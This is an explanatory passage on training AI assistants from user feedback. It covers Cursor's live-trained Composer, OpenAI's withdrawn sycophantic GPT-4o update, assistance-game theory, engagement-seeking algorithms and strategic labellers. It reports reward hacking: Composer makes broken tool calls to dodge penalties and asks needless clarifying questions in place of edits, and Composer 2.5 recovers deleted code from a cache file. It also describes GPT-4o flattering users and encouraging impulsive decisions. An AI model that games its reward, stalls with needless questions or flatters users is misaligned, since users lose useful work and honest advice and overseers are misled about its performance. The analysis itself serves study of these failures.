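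Reporting such numbers is feasible. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses data from more than 15,000 users to compare designs of a coding agent. It combines the users' ratings with predicted ratings for unrated sessions, and reports confidence intervals 40% narrower than those of a standard A/B test.

It is also unclear how much the measures in the table overlap with the reward used in training. If the model learned from whether its edits survived, a higher survival rate shows that training worked as intended but is weaker evidence that users got better code. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs found a month later, would be stronger evidence of that.

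### How Composer exploited its reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in live training.

Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls. A tool call is an instruction to do something outside the model, such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one when it was likely to fail at a task.

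Training can encourage an action that never earns a reward. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model would succeed at a certain task 20% of the time. Genuine attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including the broken calls that the system ignores. Cursor corrected the fault by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Here, those calls would earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for genuine attempts.

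The other case was harder to recognise because a good agent should ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it began to ask questions in place of risky edits. The reward never gave it a reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. The editing rate then stabilised. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

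Whether doing nothing should earn a reward of zero depends on the product. When Tab makes no suggestion, the programmer keeps typing, so 0 is a fair score. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question has lost time, and the reward should reflect that.

This failure could also have improved one of Cursor's headline measures. For example, if 100 requests lead to 80 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky edits, of which they keep 40%, users keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the agent instead asks a question in place of every risky edit, users keep 72 of 80. The survival rate rises from 80% to 90% even though the agent has produced fewer useful edits. A company that reports edit survival should therefore also report how often the agent edits.

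Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in data collection or scoring can affect the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to hide from people who need working code, and that each hack amounts to a bug report. They also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet. The reward didn't meet it in the case of the clarifying questions, and Cursor found the problem by watching the editing rate.

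### Cursor since March 2026

Cursor does not appear to have published new results from live training since its 26 March post. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, focuses on simulated training, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also describes a method much like SDPO, except that the guidance is a short hint the system inserts where the model made a mistake, rather than a user's message. In the published example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools.

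The larger set of tasks led to new forms of reward hacking. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program, and it worked out part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered such cases with automated monitoring. Simulated training therefore needs similar supervision, although a hack found there has not yet affected a customer.

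In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of how developers work with agents. These records are of past interactions, and the announcement doesn't describe updating the model every few hours after release. None of the eight Cursor posts in Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026) is about live training either. Cursor may still be running its live-training system, since companies don't announce every update.

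### Why OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

An update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

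OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

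The ratings were therefore one suspected cause among several. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but their effects could have added up. For example, if a frank answer scores 0.25 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.1 points towards flattery, any two changes would leave the frank answer ahead, but all three would put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes the ratings and keeps the other changes. It also found that a user's stored memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

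OpenAI missed the problem in offline testing because none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company was researching related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Its safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy could harm ordinary people asking for advice.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because thumbs ratings were used both to judge the model and as part of its training reward. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But if people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on thumbs ratings increases flattery, and a test based on those ratings shows an improvement. Testing more users would have made the results more precise without removing this bias.

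Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users usually rate a single answer soon after reading it. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting her job may press thumbs-up at once. If she regrets quitting months later, she is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

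OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a release even when A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and the judgement of hands-on testers gets more weight.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
- Long-term satisfaction counts for much more when the company uses feedback.
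- Users get more control, including a choice of default personalities.

The company made these commitments within days of the failure, so they are not evidence that the new process works. The commitment to block releases based on testers' judgement is the most relevant to what went wrong, because some testers had noticed a problem that the metrics did not show. Long-term satisfaction is a sensible but difficult target, because the company has to wait to measure it and many other things affect whether a person is satisfied after three months.

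### Speed, signals and finding the fault

| | Cursor Tab | Composer | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user reacts | almost at once | within an hour of most edits | usually just after reading the answer |
| Time between updates | 1.5 to 2 hours | about 5 hours | five major updates in about a year |
| What the signal measures | whether she accepts a suggestion | signs of satisfaction, and partly the edits made | whether she approves of an answer |
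| How the company found a fault | none reported | monitoring, at least for the clarifying questions | early usage and feedback after release, with earlier unease among testers |

OpenAI's users could approve of an answer long before they could know whether it was good advice, so quick feedback did not protect the company. Programmers often find out sooner that an answer is bad, because the code fails to run. This makes approval a better guide in Cursor's products. But a security flaw can go unnoticed in a codebase for years, and an edit-survival measure would count the flawed code as a success.

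Frequent updates let a company repair a fault quickly, but they also give the fault more chances to grow. OpenAI watched its new model for about two days before it was sure there was a problem. Composer could go through nine or ten cycles in that time, each training on reactions to the previous version. An automatic test before every release helps only if it covers the behaviour that is changing. A useful safeguard for both companies would be to track some behaviours outside the reward, such as how often the model asks questions, refuses, or agrees with a false statement, and to stop updating if one changes sharply.

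### Did either company adapt to changed preferences?

Neither case shows a model adapting to changes in what users wanted. Cursor's results compare two versions of the model using averages over many users. They would look the same if programmers had wanted the same things throughout and the model had become better at providing them. Tab's users, for instance, may always have disliked interruptions.

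Cursor's method could in principle adapt to a change in preferences across its whole user base. Like SDPO, it learns from reactions to the current model, so old feedback doesn't slow its adaptation. It is much less suited to adapting to one person. If the user in the running example starts wanting shorter answers, her complaints will be a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens, and the shared model will keep following the majority's preferences.

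Cursor could test for adaptation by continuing to serve an old checkpoint to a small random group of users. If the old model's results stay level while the new model's improve, the updates have probably only raised average quality. If the old model's results decline, the users or their work have changed. The company would then have to check whether preferences had changed or tasks had become harder, for example by asking people to compare both models' answers to the same requests.

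OpenAI's update was an attempt to improve the default personality for everyone. A small group of users approved of the model in an A/B test, but users reacted against it after release. They may have changed their minds about flattery, or the release may have reached many people who disliked it from the start. OpenAI's account doesn't establish which explanation is right, or whether the model itself had influenced what people approved of.

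Both companies have considered adapting to narrower groups. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, where coding habits differ from the average. OpenAI, which then had 500 million weekly users, concluded that a single default can't suit everyone, so it offers a choice of personalities. Users still have to notice that their preferences have changed and find the setting.

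## What can be guaranteed when the user and the assistant learn together?

Cursor's training system and the guarantees for dueling bandits both treat a user's reactions as data, but users learn too. Someone who keeps getting long answers may find that "in two sentences" works better than "briefly", while updates to the assistant change how it interprets both phrases. An assistance game models this situation as two players who want the same outcome, although only one of them knows what it is.

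### Why the user has a reason to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known version of this problem. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a preference $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout the game. At the start, the robot knows only how likely each value of $\theta$ is, and it learns more from what the human does.

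In one example, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ points and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1 point. But a robot that sees two staples infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. She therefore does better by making one of each, even though her own two items are then worth 0.02 points less. In the best solution, she does this whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

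Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to act in ways that teach the system. A learner that assumes people always choose what they like best will misread these users. The meaning of an act depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if her preferences were different. Her best policy can depend on what the robot currently believes. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, she can work out the robot's beliefs because both players know the starting probabilities.

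The 2016 paper computes the best pair of policies as if a designer could program both players. It leaves open how two independent players would find that pair.

### How players with the same goal can fail

Suppose a user wants either a detailed or a short answer, and can begin her request with "Explain" or "Tell me". The assistant sees only the opening words and gives a long or a short answer. Both players get 1 point if the length is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows their points over 100 rounds:

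| | Assistant gives a long answer to "Explain", a short one to "Tell me" | Assistant does the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| User writes "Explain" for detail, "Tell me" for brevity | 100 | 0 |
| User does the reverse | 0 | 100 |

Either code works perfectly if both players use it. If they start with different codes, every answer is wrong. Both then have a reason to switch, but if they switch at the same time, every answer is still wrong, and this could repeat indefinitely.

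The user and the assistant can also settle on a poor arrangement. Suppose she wants detail half the time but always opens her request with "Explain", and the assistant always gives a long answer. They earn about 50 points, and neither can do better by changing alone, because she would get a long answer however she opened and the assistant can't tell which requests call for detail.

People and language models already share a language, so a user who asks for two sentences doesn't first have to establish what the request means. The user and the model still have to work out what is left unsaid, such as whether "explain" calls for a paragraph or a page, or whether a curt request calls for a curt reply.

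### Preferences that change in every round

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version that the players repeat $T$ times. There are $N$ possible preferences, $M$ user actions and $K$ responses. The preferences $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ can differ in every round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins. In round $t$:

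1. The user sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, such as phrasing a request in a certain way.
2. The assistant sees $a_t$ but not $\theta_t$, and gives a response $y_t$.
3. Both receive the reward $r(a_t, y_t; \theta_t)$, which lies between 0 and 1.

The user knows her preference, so she can work out what any other choice would have earned. The assistant has only bandit feedback.

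A user policy $\pi_H$ assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ assigns a response to each action. Assistance regret compares the two players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$R^{\alpha}_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H(\theta_t),\, \pi_A(\pi_H(\theta_t));\, \theta_t\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, y_t; \theta_t).$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the comparison is with everything that pair would have earned, and when $\alpha$ is smaller, with only a share of it.

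A fixed pair can still give different answers in different rounds, because the user's action depends on her current preference. No learner could beat chance with the user who tosses a coin before each request to pick a length. But in the assistance game she sees the coin and can signal the result through her opening words, so a fixed pair with a shared code earns 100 points in 100 rounds. The players have to learn the code, which stays the same when her preference changes, so the regret bounds don't include a variation budget or the number of preference changes.

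The user still has to send the signal, and the assistant has to learn what it means. In the running example, the user first wants short answers at request 51. If she marks the change with a new phrase, the assistant may need a few attempts to find the right response, but it doesn't have to relearn anything when she later switches back and forth. If she phrases her requests exactly as before, the assistant can discover the change only from lower rewards.

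### Planning for both players at once

The proof begins with an imaginary planner that chooses both the user's and the assistant's policies before each round and then learns the preference. This is difficult because there are $M^N K^M$ pairs of policies. With $N = 10$ preferences, $M = 5$ user actions and $K = 10$ responses, there are nearly a trillion pairs.

The planner can ignore most of them. An assistant policy is in effect a codebook that lists one response for each user action. Once the codebook is fixed, the user should simply pick the entry that suits her best. The value of a codebook $C$ for a user with preference $\theta$ is then

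$$V_\theta(C) = \max_{(a,y) \in C} r(a,y;\theta).$$

This function is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. If every entry in a codebook is long, adding a short answer greatly helps a user who wants brevity, but it hardly helps if the codebook already has a fairly short one. The rule of one response per action forms a partition matroid, a simple structure for which good approximation methods exist.

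Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method that first allows fractional codebooks, in which "Explain" might stand half for a long answer and half for a short one. This makes the problem smooth enough for standard online optimisation. The planner then rounds the fractions at random to get a real codebook, and this step can lose value. Suppose $k$ actions each give a $1/k$ share to the one response that a user wants. The fractional codebook counts this as full value, but if the planner draws each entry independently, the response appears with probability only

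$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^k.$$

That is 75% for two actions and falls towards $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as $k$ grows. The guarantee therefore uses $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$.

### One player stays steady while the other adapts

Since no such planner controls a real user and assistant, the algorithm has the user run the planner herself on her past preferences. She follows her half of the plan whatever the assistant does, and the assistant tries to learn the other half from the rewards. This prevents the endless switching in the two-code example, because only the assistant reacts to a mismatch.

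To bound the regret, the proof adds and subtracts what the planner would have earned. This gives

$$R^{\alpha}_T \le \underbrace{R^{\alpha}_T(\text{planner})}_{\text{planning loss}} + \underbrace{R^{\text{track}}_T(\text{assistant};\, S)}_{\text{cost of following the plan}} + \delta T,$$

where $S$ limits how often the planner changes its plan, except with probability $\delta$. The middle term is tracking regret, measured against a codebook that changes with the plan. It grows with $S$, because after each change the assistant has to find the new codebook by trial and error.

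The planner must therefore change its mind rarely, even though preferences may change in every round. Random rounding threatens this, since the same fractional codebook could produce a different real one each time. The planner avoids the problem by drawing its random numbers once and reusing them. It then changes plan about $\sqrt{T}$ times, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. The assistant runs a separate learner for each user action, of the fixed-share kind that always keeps some weight on every response. Its tracking regret is of order $\sqrt{TS}$, which with $S \approx \sqrt{T}$ comes to $T^{3/4}$. The full bound is of order

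$$M^{5/4}K^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}\log(KT) + MK\sqrt{T}.$$

At this rate, halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds.

### A faster rate with a shared code

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reduce the rate to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, by letting the players agree before the game on a way to spell out any codebook as a sequence of user actions and on a random string of actions that serves as an alert. When the plan changes, the user sends the alert and then the new codebook, so the assistant doesn't have to explore. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, but it is still unknown whether players can reach this rate without such an agreement.

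With two actions, two responses and 10,000 rounds, the alert is 27 actions long and the codebook takes another 2. The chance that the alert appears by accident is below 1 in 10,000. However, the user's actions in those 29 rounds carry no information about what she currently wants, and the proof counts each round as a complete loss. A person is very unlikely to send 27 meaningless messages to signal a new way of phrasing requests.

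Both bounds are also very loose for small games. With the hidden constants set to 1 and only two actions and two responses, the first bound becomes informative after about 260 million rounds and the second after about 2 million. A sensible assistant would learn a code that the user keeps fixed within a few attempts.

### What is 63% of the best pair worth?

In large games, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than $1 - 1/e$ unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this by linking the game to the maximum coverage problem, the problem of choosing $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Each element represents a preference, and each set represents a response that satisfies the preferences in it. With $k$ user actions, the codebook has room for $k$ responses, so finding the best codebook means solving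 the coverage problem.

This limit concerns computing time in games with many actions and responses. With two of each, there are only four codebooks, and a planner can compare them all. The regret split holds for any planner, so a guarantee against the full benchmark should be possible in this small game.

The 63% guarantee can be too weak to require any communication. Suppose the user wants detail in 70 of 100 requests. The best pair earns 100 points, so the guarantee's benchmark is about 63. An assistant that ignores her phrasing and always gives long answers earns 70. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

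The benchmark is also weak when the user has too few signals. Suppose she has two phrases to express three tastes. In the first half she alternates between wanting detail and wanting brevity, and in the second half between wanting brevity and wanting a table. Any fixed pair of strategies can serve only two of the three tastes and earns at most 75% of the possible points. A user and assistant who changed their code halfway through could earn nearly all of them. Here assistance regret has the same weakness as static regret.

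### What the theorem requires of real people

The theorem requires the user to know how much she would like every response to every possible action, run an optimisation algorithm on her past preferences, and stick to the algorithm's plan even when the assistant misreads her. Real users do none of this, although many have steady habits. If a user never changes how she phrases things, the assistant's problem is easier than the one the theorem covers, because the meanings it has to learn stay fixed. But her habits limit how well the assistant can do. If she phrases every request the same way whether or not she wants detail, the assistant can't tell when she wants it.

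The proof requires the assistant to observe the reward after each response. Deployed systems receive ratings, edits and follow-up messages, which can differ systematically from how well the response serves the user, as the GPT-4o update showed. The proof has no term for this difference.

### When preferences react to the players

The guarantee also requires oblivious change, meaning that the user's preferences don't change in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using an example in which an opponent picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds. In this example, the assistant has to name the user's preference, but the user has one fewer signal than there are preferences.

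Take three preferences and two signals. To get a preference right more than half the time, the players need a signal that the assistant is more than 50% likely to read as that preference. Each signal can do this for only one preference, so at least one of the three has a success rate of 50% or less. The opponent knows both players' probabilities and always chooses that one. In hindsight, a fixed pair that handles the two most frequent preferences would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The players therefore lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, or about 17 points in 100 rounds. With $M$ signals, the loss per round is at least

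$$\frac{M-1}{2(M+1)},$$

so regret grows in proportion to $T$ however long they play.

This result is for $\alpha = 1$. It doesn't rule out the 63% guarantee in the example, because 63% of two thirds is 42%, less than the 50% that the players may still achieve. With four signals and five preferences, the benchmark is at least 80%, and 63.2% of 80% is 50.6%, so the same argument narrowly rules out the 63% guarantee as well.

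The opponent is much more hostile than a user whose tastes shift as she reads the assistant's answers. The theorem also doesn't apply if she can send at least as many signals as she has preferences, which is plausible for someone who can write whole sentences. Even then, assistance regret, unlike policy regret, doesn't account for how her preferences would have developed under different answers.

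### Assistance games in practice

Researchers who build assistants on this framework usually avoid the coordination problem by fixing a model of the user and finding the assistant's best response to it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. The system learns to predict the player's next actions and the reward, and uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. With a simulated player, it raised the completed share of the house from 70.8% to 79.8% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement learning method hardly helped, because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

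The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections too. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other excess blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a similar method could replace RLHF for language models, since the reward would depend on the user's true goal and the assistant would gain nothing by deceiving a rater. In Minecraft, the training program has access to the goal and can count correct blocks, but training on conversations would require an equally reliable score. The goal in these games also doesn't change while the player is building.

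Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, allow the user's goal to change during a conversation. A shopper might start with cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 and later rule out dairy. Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals, remove those that no longer fit and rank the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, language-model judges found that at least one version matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it.

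A smaller test of 30 multiple-choice questions shows that GOOD has more trouble proposing the right goal than ranking it. When the candidate goals included the right one, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while direct prompting found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% from simply answering with the full context. Ma and colleagues do not claim that GOOD is optimal or that it converges.

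An assistant can also ask the user what she wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which keeps several weighted guesses about the user's intent and simulates how she would reply to a question under each one. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that the user wants detail, a right answer earns 1 point, and asking a question loses 0.1 points. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting at once earns 0.8 on average and asking earns 0.9, so it should ask. If she can correct a wrong answer for a penalty of 0.3, acting at once earns $1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$ on average, so it should act without asking.

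REVOIR followed this logic in a test on ambiguous questions with Llama-3.1-8B. When the simulated user could correct answers, its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the totals for all the other methods rose. In household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new simulated users, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied 49.5%.

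In REVOIR's model, the user's intent stays the same throughout a conversation, so old messages count as much as new ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the system drop old guesses and propose new ones, which could help if the intent changes, but their tests don't include a user who changes her mind. They call trials with real users an important next step.

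## What changes when the players have different aims?

In an assistance game, the user and the assistant share a reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. Games between people and a system can also involve conflicting aims. A company that charges by the message earns more from long conversations than from short ones, and the people who rate a model's answers may care more about their influence over the model than about its accuracy.

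Researchers also use game-theory vocabulary for a training method in which two policies compete to write the answer that a preference function favours. Cai and colleagues cover both uses in their survey. In the training method, people are not players and their judgements enter only through the preference function, so an equilibrium between the two policies doesn't describe how a user and an assistant will treat each other.

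### Steering an algorithm that seeks engagement

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a user whose impulses differ from her considered choices. The user decides deliberately whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, but impulse determines how long she stays. The algorithm maximises that time. In one example, a chatbot has several modes, and its maker charges for each call. An engineer wants a quick answer, but another mode would keep her talking for longer.

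Suppose a user exchanges 10 messages on average in the long mode and 4 in the quick mode, but values an interaction at 0.8 points in the long mode and 1 point in the quick mode. Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The user commits to always accepting the quick mode and accepting the long one with probability $f$. The algorithm is given how each type of user behaves, but it has to infer her type from what she accepts and refuses. It then offers the mode with the highest expected engagement. For the long mode, that is $10f$ messages, so she must refuse it more than 60% of the time to bring it below the quick mode's 4.

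If enough other users also refuse the long mode, the algorithm opens with the quick one and she doesn't have to do anything. With these numbers, an algorithm that considers only the next interaction would open with the quick mode if more than 60% of users refused the long mode and the rest accepted either. Otherwise it opens with the long mode and she has to reveal her type, which takes only one refusal because people who prefer the long mode never refuse it. She gives up 0.8 points once and gains 0.2 points in every later interaction.

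Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. If she values a reward one interaction later at a fraction $\gamma$ of its size now, refusing is better when

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{quick}}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{long}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{quick}}}{r_{\text{quick}} - r_{\text{long}}}.$$

Her effective planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Shirali calls the shortest horizon at which she can steer the algorithm the burden of alignment. The burden here is 5 interactions, and it would be 20 if she valued the long mode at 0.95. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the long mode every time, so the algorithm in effect aligns her with its own objective even though she moves first. Over 100 interactions she earns 80 points, while a user who refuses once earns 99. Shirali proves that the user's regret stays constant if her horizon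 exceeds the burden and otherwise keeps growing.

### What a small costly signal changes

Shirali then lets the user press a button, with a little effort, to show that she dislikes what she got. The algorithm counts only engagement, so if she pressed the button but used the long mode as much as before, it would keep offering that mode, however accurately it had inferred her tastes. But the button reveals her type without a complete refusal, so she can press it and still accept the long mode slightly less than 40% of the time.

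Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the two engagement lengths, here $4/10$, and $c$ the cost of pressing the button. The required horizon falls to

$$\frac{r_{\text{quick}} - (\rho\, r_{\text{long}} - c)}{r_{\text{quick}} - r_{\text{long}}}.$$

With $c = 0.05$, the horizon is 3.65 interactions, 27% shorter than before. The button shortens the horizon less as the long mode becomes more absorbing. If she stayed in that mode for 40 messages, $\rho$ would be 0.1 and the horizon would be 4.85, only 3% shorter.

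### How well does this describe a chatbot?

Shirali's paper contains proofs and no experiments, although it cites evidence that people change what they engage with to influence later recommendations. The main results cover two kinds of content. They assume that the user knows what each kind is worth to her, that her interest stays fixed during a session, and that the algorithm knows the pattern of use for every type of user.

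The assumption about the algorithm's aim is the least certain one for language models. A company that sells unlimited use for a monthly fee pays for every extra message, so it may want short conversations as much as the engineer does. Shirali's framework also allows other aims, such as human approval. With that aim, it could describe someone who enjoys flattery in the moment but is better off with frank advice, and who would have to stop using the flattering mode to get that advice.

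A chatbot user can also write "too long, give me two sentences", which takes a little effort, like using the button. Under Shirali's assumptions, the complaint works only if she would also use the long mode less. An assistant trained to follow instructions should comply even if she wouldn't, so its user is in a much easier position than the theorem suggests.

Changing preferences add to the burden because Shirali treats a person who wants something different in a later session as a new type, whom the algorithm has to identify again. In the example, even a perfectly patient user gains nothing by refusing the long mode if the session has five or fewer interactions.

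### Labellers who want influence

A developer who combines feedback from many people faces a different conflict. Someone who slightly prefers one answer may report an extreme preference to pull the average towards his own view. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model this as a game that $N$ labellers repeat over $T$ periods, such as weeks. In each period:

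1. Each labeller $i$ sees pairs of answers and reports the probability $q_i$ that the first of a pair is better.
2. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it with DPO.
3. The company deploys the model and learns from its customers which answer was in fact better, recorded as $p = 1$ or $p = 0$. It then adjusts the weights.

Hao and Duan measure regret as the squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single labeller in hindsight. If the weights stay equal, regret can grow in proportion to the number of periods, $T$. Suppose one of five labellers is always right and the other four are always wrong. The reliable labeller always gets a fifth of the weight, so when the first answer is better, the average report is 0.2 instead of 1 and the squared error is 0.64. After 100 periods the regret is 64.

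Their alternative reduces each labeller's weight according to his error:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\Big(1 - \alpha\,(q_i - p)^2\Big),$$

where the squared error is an average over the period's pairs. With a suitable step size $\alpha$, the regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}},$$

or about 27 in the example. The actual figure there would be about 7, because the four unreliable labellers soon lose most of their influence.

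The rule also rewards honesty. If a labeller believes that the first answer is better with probability $P$, the squared error he expects from reporting $q$ is

$$P(1-q)^2 + (1-P)q^2 = (q-P)^2 + P(1-P).$$

He can't control the second term, and the first is zero only if he reports $q = P$. With $P = 0.7$, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. Since each new weight is a multiple of the previous one, exaggerating also reduces his influence in every later period.

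Taking the median report, a standard remedy for exaggeration, does not work here. It is normally safe because people who care about the outcome can't move the median closer to their own view by lying. Hao and Duan's labellers instead want the system to choose their report, so they all converge on a common number that need not be anyone's real opinion. Regret can again grow in proportion to $T$.

### What counts as an honest report?

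The proof assumes that a labeller's own preference is also his forecast of what customers will prefer. But a labeller with unusual tastes may know that most customers don't share them. If he prefers detailed answers with probability 0.9 but expects only 30% of customers to agree, he keeps the most weight by reporting 0.3. The rule therefore rewards labellers for predicting what customers will prefer, and one who honestly reports a minority taste loses influence.

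Hao and Duan also define influence as a labeller's weight, but the average depends on his share of the total weight, so raising his weight and raising his share are slightly different aims. Suppose two labellers have equal weight, one is undecided at 0.5 and the other reports 0.9. The undecided labeller can raise his expected share in the next period by reporting slightly above 0.5, because he gains share more easily in one outcome than in the other. The advantage is tiny, but the proof of honesty doesn't cover it.

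The guarantee is for static regret, so it doesn't help when the best labeller changes. If one of two labellers is always right for 50 periods and the other is always right for the next 50, their weights are equal again only after period 100. Adding a little weight to every labeller in each period would shorten this delay, but the modified rule would need a new proof that labellers do best by reporting honestly.

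In the simulations, the labellers' preferences and the correct answers came from a random generator, and no real person tried to manipulate the system. The rule also depends on learning the right answer for every pair in every period. A company with those answers could train on them directly and might not need the labellers much.

### Two policies and a cycle

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a game between policies to deal with cyclic preferences. Their Leader, with policy $\pi$, answers the request. Their Follower, with policy $\omega$, reads the request and that answer and tries to write a better one. If $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the KL penalties are left out, the objective is

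$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The Leader therefore looks for an answer that is hard to improve on. With the penalties included, the game has exactly one solution.

Suppose a population has these tastes:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | detailed | short | table |
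| 35% | short | table | detailed |
| 25% | table | detailed | short |

The pooled preferences again form a cycle: 65% prefer detailed answers to short ones, 75% prefer short ones to tables, and 60% prefer tables to detailed answers. No single reward can represent them, so the result of RLHF depends on which pairs the developer collected. Detailed answers get the highest reward if the data contain no comparisons between tables and detailed answers, while short answers get it if the data contain no comparisons between detailed and short answers.

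Nash learning from human feedback avoids this dependence by having two policies choose at the same time. In equilibrium, each gives detailed answers 50% of the time, short ones 20% and tables 30%. Every format wins half its comparisons against this mixture, but the user can't predict which format she will get.

In the Stackelberg game, the Follower replies to a detailed response with a table, to a table with a short response, and to a short response with a detailed one. The Leader compares its worst cases, which are its win rates against these replies. A detailed response wins 40% of the time, a short one 35% and a table 25%, so the Leader always gives a detailed response.

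This can help a single user who keeps asking for another version. The Follower goes through all three formats by repeatedly improving on its last answer. It gives 40% of users their first choice within one answer, 65% within two and everyone within three. Independent draws from the Nash mixture do so for about 35%, 55% and 69%. However, offering each format once, in order of popularity, would reach 40%, 75% and 100%. The Follower offers a table second because 60% of all users prefer it to the detailed answer, even though more of the users who haven't yet received their favourite want a short one.

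### Results with language models

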